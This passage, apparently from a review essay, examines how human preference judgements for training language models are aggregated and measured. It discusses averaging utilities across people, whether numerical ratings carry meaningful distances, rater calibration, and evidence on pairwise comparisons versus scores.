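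Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers then fitted utilities to these estimates and treated the average utilities as the truth. RLHF ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the average and the sign estimator 8%, although the simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. But a single language model simulated all 200 people, and real users may disagree more widely and less symmetrically. The population split 60% to 40% is not symmetric, and at η = 50 the sign estimator would choose A.

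Another approach is to record who made each judgement. Halpern and colleagues compare a population in which everyone is indifferent with one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. With one comparison per person, each option wins half the time in both populations. Two comparisons per person can distinguish them, because people with strong preferences answer related questions consistently and indifferent people do not. Under some further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgements by the same person to estimate how much people disagree, and use that estimate to correct DPO.

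A developer who knows something about the users can also give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to a list of groups that may overlap, such as older users and users with children. The method needs one comparison per person, but the developer has to know each person's groups both in training and in use. With enough data, it gives every group on the list the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit permits, the group's distortion approaches 1. Small groups need more data, because the error depends on how many of their members take part.

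They tested the new method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treating the ratings as utilities and converting them into one noiseless comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with the new method. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning on the whole population left some group worse off than no training. Although 1.28 is small compared with the theoretical limit for noiseless comparisons, which is infinite, no method could have done very badly in this test, because there were only four options and a KL limit kept every policy fairly close to random.

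### Adding up utilities across people

All these results assume that the goal is to maximise average utility, which requires a unit shared by everyone. Suppose a developer measures each user's utilities perfectly from choices between lotteries. These choices determine everything except the zero and the unit of each person's scale. In the population of 60% and 40%, dividing the minority's utilities by ten reduces their preference for B from 0.9 to 0.09. Their choices between lotteries would stay the same, but A would now be better on average, by 0.024. Making the ratings of A and B more precise would not show which unit is correct.

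One common solution is to set everyone's best option to 1 and worst to 0. With two answers, every preference then has a strength of 1, and the average follows the majority. Gölz and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, but they also give everyone the same η, which is itself a comparison between people. If one person chooses more consistently than another, the model treats the difference as a stronger preference, when it could equally come from greater care or expertise.

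The usual defence of averaging is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Both Aouad et al. and Wojtowicz et al. rely on it. If individuals and society all have preferences between lotteries that satisfy the conditions for expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights. Doubling one person's utilities and halving that person's weight leaves the sum unchanged, so choosing weights and choosing a common unit are the same problem.

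Critics have challenged both Harsanyi's conditions and the interpretation of his theorem. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility to society. If two people have an equal claim to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but Harsanyi's conditions imply that society should be indifferent between the two. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, argued that the utilities in the theorem only represent choices between lotteries. Their sum measures total welfare only if they also measure how well off people are, which the theorem does not establish.

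Shirali and colleagues offer a more practical argument for averaging. They show that, because comparisons don't determine where zero lies on each person's utility scale, a weighted sum is essentially the only way to combine utilities that ranks answers the same wherever the zeros are. Maximising the utility of the worst-off person, for example, requires knowing who is worst off, which can't be worked out from comparisons. This explains why averaging suits the data, but it is not a moral reason to prefer it. Halpern and colleagues contrast an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but people who care about equality would choose the first. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer could instead maximise the total while limiting the harm to any person or group, although somebody still has to set the limit.

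Personalised answers avoid some of the need to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. If half of the users value only answer A and the other half value only answer B, any single policy achieves half of the possible utility on average, while giving each user the answer they value achieves all of it. Halpern and colleagues caution that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Shirali and colleagues add that a common policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For those questions, a developer still has to decide how much each person's preferences count.

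## Do numerical ratings supply the missing distances?

Ratings of 5 for one answer and 3 for another appear to show how much better the first answer is, which a comparison does not. A developer can average ratings over many raters and prompts, but the averages are useful only if the developer knows how much difference in quality each step on the scale represents.

Suppose three raters grade answer A 2, 2 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and grade answer B 3, 3 and 2. If the steps between grades are equal, A has the higher average, 3.0 to 2.67. But these raters might consider a 3 adequate and see little difference between adequate, good and excellent answers. Values of 0, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 for the five grades would then describe their views better. These values keep the grades in the same order, but B now has the higher average, 3.33 to 3.0.

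| Answer | Grades | Average with equal steps | Respaced grades | Average after respacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 5 | 3.0 | 2, 2, 5 | 3.0 |
| B | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 | 4, 4, 2 | 3.33 |

We can explain the reversal by counting how many raters score each answer above each step of the scale. Two raters give B at least a 3 and only one gives A at least a 3, so B gains the step from 2 to 3 once more than A does. One rater gives A a 5 and nobody gives B more than a 3, so only A gains the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5. A therefore has the higher average only if the distance from 3 to 5 is greater than the distance from 2 to 3, and the ratings don't show whether it is.

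Answer A has a higher average than B, however the grades are spaced, if at least as many raters place A as place B at or above each grade, and more do so for at least one grade. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. If more raters place A at or above one grade but more place B at or above another, as here, some spacings give A the higher average and others give it to B.

Medians avoid the problem, as *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out for surveys of life satisfaction. The median grade is 2 for A and 3 for B, and B's stays higher under any respacing that keeps the grades in order. But A's median would still be 2 if the rater who gave it a 5 had given it a 2, so an optimiser can't learn from the median how much that rater gained.

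### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have examined this problem most closely in surveys that ask people how happy they are. Bond and Lang argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019) that such surveys can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. Their argument holds even if everyone answers honestly, understands the question and means the same thing by "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy".

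Happiness varies continuously, so each of these answers covers a range. A researcher sees what share of a group falls in each range, but to calculate an average they have to assume a shape for the whole distribution, usually a normal one. Bond and Lang compare two groups in an example from their 2016 draft.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
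| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |
| Mean of the fitted normal distribution | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.68 |

The scale sets the lower boundary between answers at 0 and the upper one at 1. Group B has a higher mean than group A but is more spread out, and its least happy 13% are less happy than A's. Neither group dominates the other, so the order of the means depends on how one measures happiness.

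To reverse the order, one can replace each level of happiness X with −e^(−cX), where c is a positive constant. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the differences among unhappy people. If X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

−e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

so a wide spread now counts against a group. Once c exceeds about 1.75, A has the higher average. At c = 2 the averages are −0.75 for A and −0.77 for B. The new distributions are about as lopsided as American incomes, which Bond and Lang use as a reference point, although here the long tail is at the bottom.

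Bond and Lang prove that for two normal distributions, some transformation of this kind, or its mirror image, always reverses the order unless the standard deviations are exactly equal, which a sample can never establish. In a 2018 appendix, they applied the method to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and found transformations that reversed the findings. Some reversals required much more distortion than others. For example, American happiness has a slight negative relationship with national income. A c of 0.68 removes it, but a statistically significant positive relationship, at the 5% level, requires a c of 2.25.

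In their appendix, Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups place the boundaries between answers at the same points. Three possible answers are too few for this test, but four are enough if we assume a normal distribution or a simple transformation of it. They rejected common boundaries in every case they could test.

They stress that the argument applies to any scale that sorts a continuous quantity into a few ordered categories, not just to happiness scales. Cleanliness grades for restaurants are one example, and grades for a chatbot's answers are another.

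### Does prediction show that the numbers are real?

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, defend such numbers by looking at what people do after giving them. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades. People rated how satisfied they were with their home, partner, job or health, and the researchers checked whether, a year later, they had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital.

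In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single satisfaction number predicted these events better than a set of variables such as income, education and marital status. Some margins were tiny, as with separations in Germany, where the two models explained 15.4% and 15.1% of the variation. For job changes in Britain, they explained 4.4% and 2.0%. Kaiser and Oswald also found that the chance of leaving fell by a roughly similar amount with each extra point of satisfaction. The relationship was not perfectly linear, but allowing for a curve improved the predictions very little. They conclude that people choose their numbers as if they had a reliable internal scale.

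Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues argue in *Discourse on measurement* (2025) that a number can predict an outcome without measuring it. The number of Beach Boys records a person has bought probably predicts arthritis, because older people have bought more of them, but it is not a measure of health. Even a straight-line relationship does not show that two instruments measure the same thing. The weight of a stack of identical blocks rises in a straight line with its height, but a balance and a ruler measure different things. Bond and Lang make a similar point about school tests, whose scores predict later earnings although researchers generally accept that they only rank pupils.

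Kaiser and Oswald's graphs also combine two unknown relationships, between grades and feelings and between feelings and the chance of leaving. A straight line implies evenly spaced grades only if the second relationship is also a straight line. If each extra unit of misery raised the chance of leaving by more than the one before, the same graph would mean the grades were unevenly spaced. Finding similar lines in four areas of life makes a coincidence less likely, but people's behaviour could follow the same curve in all four. The study is good evidence that satisfaction ratings carry information, but much weaker evidence that the steps between them are equal.

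### How uneven are the steps?

According to *A Happy Probability* (2024), asking whether ratings are ordinal or cardinal is too narrow, and researchers should ask how close ratings come to being cardinal. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to measure this by asking 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Each person then moved sliders representing the grades, which started in random positions on a line, to show how far apart the grades had seemed when they answered.

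Their measure of unevenness is

C = (standard deviation of the gaps between grades) / (largest standard deviation possible)

which is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was 0.174 among the 883 people who passed checks on attention and comprehension, after a correction for people who had not moved the sliders far enough. About 36% wanted their gaps to be exactly equal, and very few people had a C above 0.5.

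The method relies on people knowing how they used the scale. As a check, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then state it in ordinary units. The average heights at each grade gave a C of about 0.14. The same test with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another.

By this measure, the respacing that put answer B ahead of answer A is unusually uneven, with a C of 0.35. But a milder respacing, with the five grades at 1, 2.09, 3.55, 4.27 and 5, is enough to make the two answers tie. Its C is 0.17, almost exactly the average Kaiser and Lepinteur measured, although their scale had eleven grades and was about people's lives.

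They then tested how often unevenness would change published results. Their database covers 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimated effects. If any order-preserving respacing is allowed, about 60% of the effects can change sign. If C can be no higher than about 0.2, the share falls to 25%, and almost none of the papers' main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level can change. This supports Kaiser and Vendrik's earlier reply to Bond and Lang, in which they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables of interest.

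The relative sizes of effects were much less stable. Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the harm of unemployment with the benefit of a rise in income. Across nine studies, the average ratio ranged from about 2 to 5 under plausible spacings. In a separate analysis of 1.2 million responses from Americans, they calculated how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. For someone on the median income, this was about $226,000 a year if the steps were equal, and between $186,000 and $312,000 with a C of up to 0.2.

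An optimiser depends on how large one improvement is relative to another. Ratings may reliably show that correct drug doses and a pleasant tone both improve an answer, without showing how much pleasantness would compensate for a small loss of dose accuracy.

Experiments on emotions also suggest that ratings are only roughly evenly spaced. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* (2024) compares people's direct ratings with a scale inferred from their other judgements. In one study, among people whose inferred scale passed a test for equal intervals, 44% also passed with their ratings of pleasure and 23% with their ratings of disgust. The two scales still correlated at about 0.8 on average, but for disgust the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.96 across individuals. An average across people can therefore be reasonable even when some individuals' ratings are a poor measure of distance.

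Kaiser and Lepinteur found no strong pattern in who spaced their grades unevenly or where the uneven gaps fell. If the same is true of people who rate chatbots, some of the distortion should cancel out when many of them grade the same answer. It would not cancel out if the instructions led all raters to space the grades unevenly in the same way, for instance by describing 3 as "acceptable" and 2 as "unusable".

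### The number of levels people can use

Replacing a 5-point scale with a 100-point one may not give finer distances, because people can reliably assign only a few absolute levels. Psychologists have known this since George Miller's 1956 review. In a typical experiment, people hear tones that differ only in loudness, one at a time, and identify each by its number in the set. They make many mistakes even when they can easily tell neighbouring tones apart in a direct comparison.

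*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) collects the limits that researchers have measured. They are given in bits, where n bits correspond to 2ⁿ levels that a person could identify without error.

| What varies | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness of a solution | 1.7 | 3 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1.9 to 2.2 | 4 to 5 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5 to 8 |
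| Colour (hue) | 3.1 to 3.5 | 9 to 11 |

Spreading items further apart hardly improves how accurately people identify them once people can distinguish neighbouring items. In one experiment, doubling the range of the tones, from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz, had almost no effect on accuracy. People also identify the highest and lowest items more accurately than those in the middle, partly because items at the ends have neighbours on only one side to be confused with.

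These limits apply to items that differ in a single respect, such as loudness. Chatbot answers differ in many respects, so raters may be able to distinguish more levels of quality. Even so, the experiments give reason to doubt that the difference between 71 and 74 on a 100-point scale means much.

People also simplify long scales. Barrington-Leigh (2018), in *A critique of the econometrics of happiness*, found that answers on an 11-point scale of life satisfaction bunched at 0, 5 and 10. He argues that people differ in how well they can cope with so many grades, which can bias comparisons between groups. After he corrected for this in Canadian data, the estimated effects of education and income on life satisfaction were significantly larger. Bunching at the top is also a problem for developers, because if raters give 10 to every answer they consider very good, the ratings can't show further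 improvement.

### The influence of earlier items

Ratings also depend on what the rater has just seen. In experiments on loudness, people tend to underestimate the loudness of a tone that follows a softer one and overestimate it after a louder one. Tones from further back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Stewart and colleagues say they know of no such experiment without strong sequence effects, except where people make no mistakes. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli* (2002), they had also found strong effects when people sorted items into categories, so a thumbs up or down may not avoid them.

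Stewart and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people have no lasting scale for absolute levels. They judge how the current item differs from the previous one and use that difference to adjust the previous item's correct label. If rating worked this way, each score would be a comparison with the previous item. The explanation is disputed. Critics found that people are more accurate after large jumps between items, which the model did not seem to predict. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007) that the model does predict this when its parameters are estimated properly, although it underestimates the effect. Later experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* provided further evidence against the model.

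Whichever explanation of sequence effects is correct, a developer can reduce the damage by showing answers to each rater in a different random order. Earlier items then add noise to the scores without consistently favouring particular answers. Random ordering doesn't help if a rater's standards drift over weeks. If someone grades more strictly in September than in June, a new model rated in September will look worse than an equally good older model rated in June.

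### What standardising repairs and erases

Raters also use the same scale differently. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, give the example of a lenient reviewer who always scores between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who always scores between 0 and 0.4. The lenient reviewer's least favourite item therefore gets a higher score than the strict reviewer's favourite.

The usual correction is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If a lenient rater grades three answers 3, 4 and 5 and a strict rater grades the same answers 1, 2 and 3, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Dividing by the standard deviation also corrects for a cautious rater who uses only a narrow part of the scale, because it gives every rater's scores the same spread.

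But a high average can mean either that the rater is lenient or that the answers were good. Suppose the two raters had graded different answers, and the first rater's were all better. Standardising would give both batches an average of zero and erase the difference in quality. Random assignment makes this less likely, but chance differences remain large when each rater grades only a few answers. Similarly, standardising June's and September's scores separately to correct for drift would remove any real improvement in the model along with the change in strictness.

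Dividing by the standard deviation can also erase differences in strength.

| Rater | Scores for answers 1, 2 and 3 | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for answer 3 | 3, 3, 4 | −0.71, −0.71, 1.41 |
| Strong preference for answer 3 | 1, 1, 5 | −0.71, −0.71, 1.41 |

If both raters used the scale in the same way, the original scores correctly showed that the second rater cared four times as much about the difference. If the first rater was just more reluctant to use extreme grades, the standardised scores are more accurate. The scores don't show which is true, so standardising them sets how much each rater's preferences count by convention.

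Standardising ratings separately for each prompt does more damage, because it gives every prompt the same spread of scores. The optimiser then lacks the common unit it needs to compare differences in score across prompts.

Standardising a rater's scores cannot correct uneven steps, because it shifts and rescales the whole scale but keeps the gaps in the same proportion. If the step from 2 to 3 means four times as much to a rater as the step from 4 to 5, the standardised scores will still record the two steps as equal.

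Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning, who reported that attempts to normalise reviewers' scores were generally "significantly harmful". When a rater scores only one item, as often happens when a company tests two versions of a website, nobody can estimate that rater's average or spread.

### Can scores of unknown meaning still help?

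These difficulties have led many researchers to discard the numbers and keep only each rater's ranking. Wang and Shah prove that this throws away useful information even if all we know about how raters use the scale is that each gives better items higher scores.

In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two reviewers each score a different one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer sees both items, so there is no ranking, and a method based on rankings can only guess. Choosing the item with the higher score is no better in the worst case. If one reviewer always gives higher scores than the other, this rule picks whichever item went to the lenient reviewer, and it is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat guessing for every pair of reviewers.

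A rule that includes some randomness can. It chooses the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(d)) / 2

where d is the difference between the scores and w is a function that rises with d from 0 towards 1, such as d/(1 + d). A larger gap makes the rule more likely to trust the scores.

Suppose the strict reviewer would give the better item 0.3 and the worse one 0.1, while the lenient reviewer would give them 0.9 and 0.7.

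| Reviewer of the better item | Score of the better item | Score of the worse item | Chance of choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.3 | 0.7 | 36% |
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 72% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 54% of the time. It works because the scores differ by more when the better item scores higher (0.8) than when the worse one does (0.4). The same is true for any two reviewers. Subtracting the worse item's score from the better item's in each assignment gives two results, which add up to the strict reviewer's gap between the items plus the lenient reviewer's gap, here 0.2 + 0.2. Both gaps are positive, so if one result is negative, the other must be positive and larger in size.

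The same idea works with more reviewers and more items. When each of many reviewers scores one of two items, Wang and Shah pair the reviewers, apply the rule to each pair and take a majority vote. They prove that this always beats guessing, while comparing the two items' average or median scores does not. For longer lists, they start from an order that agrees with all the reviewers' rankings, then use scores to order neighbouring items whose order the rankings don't determine. If all true orders are equally likely, this recovers the correct one more often than any method that uses rankings alone.

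The guaranteed advantage can be extremely small, and the rule's protection against bad calibration reduces accuracy when raters are well calibrated. In one simulation, Wang and Shah tested the rule with two perfectly calibrated reviewers, who always give the better item the higher score. The rule still chose the wrong item about 38% of the time. When one reviewer's scores were all a full point too high, it was wrong about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer with good reason to think that raters are roughly calibrated would do better to trust the scores.

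Wang and Shah also limit their claim to settings such as peer review, where people spend considerable time on each judgement. They note that in quick online tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and rankings are often easier and faster to give. Much rating of chatbot answers probably falls between these two cases.

Even where the method works, it recovers only the order of the items. Suppose two items have true values of 1 and 0, and the reviewers give them the scores in the table. Other reviewers could give the same scores to items with true values of 1 and 0.99. We cannot tell from any number of such scores which pair of values is correct unless we know something about how the reviewers use the scale.

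## Are people more accurate when they compare or when they score?

Anyone who has a set of scores can work out the ranking, and that ranking can't contain more information than the scores. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that no operation on data can add information about whatever the data describe. Scores may therefore seem at least as informative as comparisons.

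But the inequality covers only rankings derived from scores. A rater who compares two answers directly works from the answers themselves and may make fewer mistakes. Suppose a person estimates that one circle fills 30% of a box and another fills 28%. If such estimates are often off by 5 points, ranking the circles by them is little better than chance. The same person may see at once which circle is larger when the two are side by side.

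### Seven tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each task had 100 workers, who earned 20 cents each, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to score or compare. Those who scored gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two American cities. Those who compared saw the same items in pairs and picked the one in each pair they thought had the larger number. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score, counting a tie as half an error.

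Five of the tasks had correct answers. The other two, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of image search results, did not, so "error" for these means how often workers disagreed with one another. A year later, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reported revised figures, some of which changed a lot.

| Task | Error in 2014 version, comparing / scoring | Error in 2015 version, comparing / scoring | Seconds per task in 2015 version, comparing / scoring |
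|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 / 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 / 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 / 144 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 / 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 / 134 |
| Quality of taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 / 342 |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 / 185 |

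In the 2014 version, comparing produced fewer errors than scoring on every task. The result was most striking for distances. Workers' scores put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, almost as many as guessing would, and took 305 seconds to collect, against 84 for comparisons. In the revision, scores for distances put 20% of pairs in the wrong order and took 144 seconds, and scoring was slightly better than comparing for taglines.

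Comparing still has a clear advantage on the circles and the piano notes, which people judge by eye and ear. With only about 50 workers in each format, chance could explain differences of two or three points. Judging the taglines is probably the closest of the seven tasks to judging a chatbot's answers, since workers had to weigh originality, clarity and relevance. The formats did about equally well on that task.

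Comparing was also faster on every task, taking between 44% and 73% as long as scoring. But these times are for a whole task, and the comparison version grouped the items into pairs, so it may have asked for only half as many answers. The time per answer may therefore have been similar.

### How much less noisy comparisons have to be

Even if comparisons contain fewer errors, each one has only two possible results, while a score can take many values. Shah and colleagues worked out how these two effects balance in a simple model. There are d items, each with a hidden quality between −B and B. A score equals an item's quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison follows Thurstone's model, in which the noise in the difference between two items has standard deviation σ. If people make n judgements, spread evenly over the items or pairs, and n is large enough,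 the average squared error per item is

scores: σ_c² × d/n

comparisons: between b₁ × σ² × d/n and b₂ × σ² × d/n

This is the worst-case error of the best possible estimation method. The numbers b₁ and b₂ depend on B and σ, but not on d or n. The formula for scores follows from the usual rule for averages, since each item receives n/d scores and averaging them divides the variance by n/d.

In both formats, doubling the number of judgements halves the error, and doubling the number of items doubles it. A developer's choice of format therefore depends only on how noisy each kind of judgement is, not on the size of the project. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few judgements in each format on items whose true values are known, to measure the noise. Comparisons are better if b₂σ² is less than σ_c², and scores are better if b₁σ² is greater than σ_c².

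The rule is hard to apply because b₁ and b₂ are far apart. If σ equals B, the formulas in the 2014 version give about 0.00002 and 10,000, so comparisons are guaranteed to be better only if scores have 100 times as much noise as comparisons. Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary to later work, and Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* has since improved the lower bounds.

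For items of nearly equal quality, a more useful boundary comes from a standard large-sample approximation, in which the error of comparisons is about 0.79 × σ² × d/n. Comparisons are then better if σ is less than about 1.13σ_c. If people compared two items by scoring each one and subtracting, σ would be √2 × σ_c, or about 1.41σ_c, because the noise in both scores would contribute. Comparing directly therefore has to be about 20% less noisy than subtracting scores before it gives better estimates. In the published version of 2016, Shah et al. conclude from their experiments only that σ is less than √2 × σ_c, which refutes the argument from information theory but doesn't show that comparisons are more accurate. When items differ widely in quality, comparisons need a larger advantage, because near-unanimous choices give little information about how far apart the items are.

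The model also favours scores by assuming that their noise averages out, whereas real raters can be consistently harsh or lenient. But it assumes that the pairs are well chosen too, which favours comparisons. If raters compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the error per item grows at least with the square of the number of items, because small errors add up along the chain. Comparing every item with one reference item, or comparing all the pairs, avoids this.

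Shah and colleagues also estimated the items' true values from the judgements of five randomly chosen workers in each format, and repeated this 100 times. They rescaled the estimates and the true values to a common range before measuring the error. They also calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Squared error, comparing / scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing / scoring |
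|---|---|---|
| Number of spelling mistakes | 0.358 / 0.350 | 0.277 / 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 / 0.330 | 0.547 / 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 / 0.508 | 0.513 / 0.304 |

The comparisons gave a more accurate order than the scores on all three tasks. On two of them, they also gave better estimates of how far apart the items were, although no worker had stated a distance. Thurstone's model estimated these distances from the pattern of choices, and its assumptions were evidently good enough for those two tasks.

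The result for cities is a little puzzling. A tau of 0.085 means that the combined scores of five workers ordered only 54% of pairs correctly, yet the workers' individual scores ordered 80% correctly in the revised figures. A few wild guesses in miles could explain this, because one extreme number can distort an average of five. A careless worker can do less damage in a comparison, where the worst possible answer is one wrong choice.

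### Learning from error-free labels

The choice between comparisons and scores can also matter when the labels contain no human error. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that knew the true reward for every clip of behaviour. They trained one reward model to predict which of two clips had the higher total reward and another to predict each clip's total.

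Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting total rewards on simulated robots, with 700 labels per run. Christiano and colleagues think this was because the size of the rewards varied widely, which made exact totals hard to learn. On Atari games, they had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed this difficulty. The two formats still performed differently on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

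This is evidence that comparisons can be easier for a network to learn from, but it isn't evidence about human accuracy. Christiano and colleagues' remark that people find comparing easier came from what they observed in their own work, not from this test.

### Translation: from rankings to scores and back to pairs

Machine translation researchers have probably compared judgement formats for longer than anyone else in language technology. The Conference on Machine Translation runs a yearly contest in which people judge the competing systems. Until 2016, its official results came from rankings. A judge saw a sentence, a human translation and up to five machine translations, and ranked the machine translations, with ties allowed. The organisers then split the rankings into pairwise comparisons, about 570,000 of them in 2016.

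That year they also tried direct assessment, in which a judge sees one translation and marks from 0 to 100 how well it expresses the meaning of the human version. According to the slides *Direct Assessment* (2016), the correlation between the ranking results and the direct assessment results ranged from 0.92 to 0.997 across seven language pairs. Direct assessment needed about 2.5 hours of work per system, compared with about 8 for ranking, and crowd workers could judge all the translations into English. The contest adopted it as its standard method in 2017.

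The field's move to scores therefore had more to do with cost than with accuracy. The high correlations are between results for whole systems, each based on hundreds or thousands of judgements, so most individual errors cancelled out. They don't show that either format is reliable for a single translation, and that reliability matters more for a reward model that learns from individual judgements.

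Direct assessment was later partly displaced by methods in which people look for errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and label its type and severity, and a formula converts these labels into a score. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) lists the usual weights: 25 points for a passage that isn't a translation at all, 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A translation with one major and two minor errors therefore scores 7, where lower is better. The weights give every translator the same unit, but they depend on someone's judgement that a major error is as bad as five minor ones.

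*Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes direct assessment as noisy and MQM as expensive, and proposes a method between the two, in which annotators mark errors and their severity, but not their type, and then give the translation an overall score. In its tests, annotators agreed with each other more than they did when using MQM, and worked 32% faster. Their overall scores were also better than scores calculated from the marked errors alone, so it was still worth asking for a score after they had marked the errors.

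Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, then used three formats to test what happens when translators see two translations at once. In ordinary MQM, translators marked the errors in one translation at a time. In side-by-side MQM, they saw two translations and marked the errors in both. In side-by-side ranking, they only rated which translation was better, on a five-point scale from much better on one side to much better on the other. The same three professionals judged each translation in all three formats, so differences between people can't explain differences between the formats. The researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality, so the choices were hard.

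They turned every judgement into a preference or a tie and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| MQM, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Ranking, side by side | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Agreement was low in every format. It was barely higher when people chose the better of two translations than when they scored translations separately, although Song and colleagues estimate that choosing costs about a third less than MQM. Agreement was highest with side-by-side MQM, in which people saw two translations together but still judged each one in detail.

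This may be because translators who saw two translations separately often marked an error in only one of them, even when both contained it. In Chinese to English, they marked the shared error in the same place in both translations 27% of the time, compared with 68% when they saw the translations together. In English to German, the figures were 45% and 79%. Consistency also rose, but by less, between translations that had not appeared side by side, perhaps because seeing pairs made translators more alert to errors.

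When people compare options instead of scoring them, they usually see both options together and answer with a choice instead of a number. Song and colleagues' results suggest that most of the benefit comes from seeing the options together. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, found something similar for AI judges, which graded answers from 1 to 5 using detailed criteria. The judges were substantially more reliable when they saw two answers together and graded each one than when they graded answers separately. This improved their reliability more than giving them graded examples did.

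However, these studies measured different things. Translators can agree and still be wrong, because people who see the same pair can make the same mistake. For example, if a longer translation makes a shorter one look careless, all three translators may mark the shorter one down.

### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, a person sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. Four items form six pairs, and these two choices settle the order of five of those pairs, all except the pair made up of the two items not picked. An item's score is the share of times people chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst, so it runs from −1 to 1. An item that appears in ten sets and is chosen as best in six and worst in one scores 0.5.

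Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale in 2017. People used each method to judge about 3,200 English words and short phrases on how positive or negative they were. To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split each method's judgements into two halves, calculated scores from each half and checked how closely the two sets of scores matched. With the same total number of judgements, best-worst scaling was significantly more reliable.

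The advantage may be smaller for long chatbot answers, because a person can take in four words at a glance but would have to read and remember four answers. Shah and colleagues also prove that choosing the best of several items, instead of the better of two, changes the error only by a constant factor. Larger sets can reduce the number of screens a rater sees, but they don't change how the error falls as judgements accumulate.

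### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

If ratings and comparisons measured the same quality with different amounts of noise, a developer could choose the cheaper format and collect more data. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the two formats lead to the same preferences, using 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgements of three of them. An answer rated higher than the other in its pair counted as preferred.

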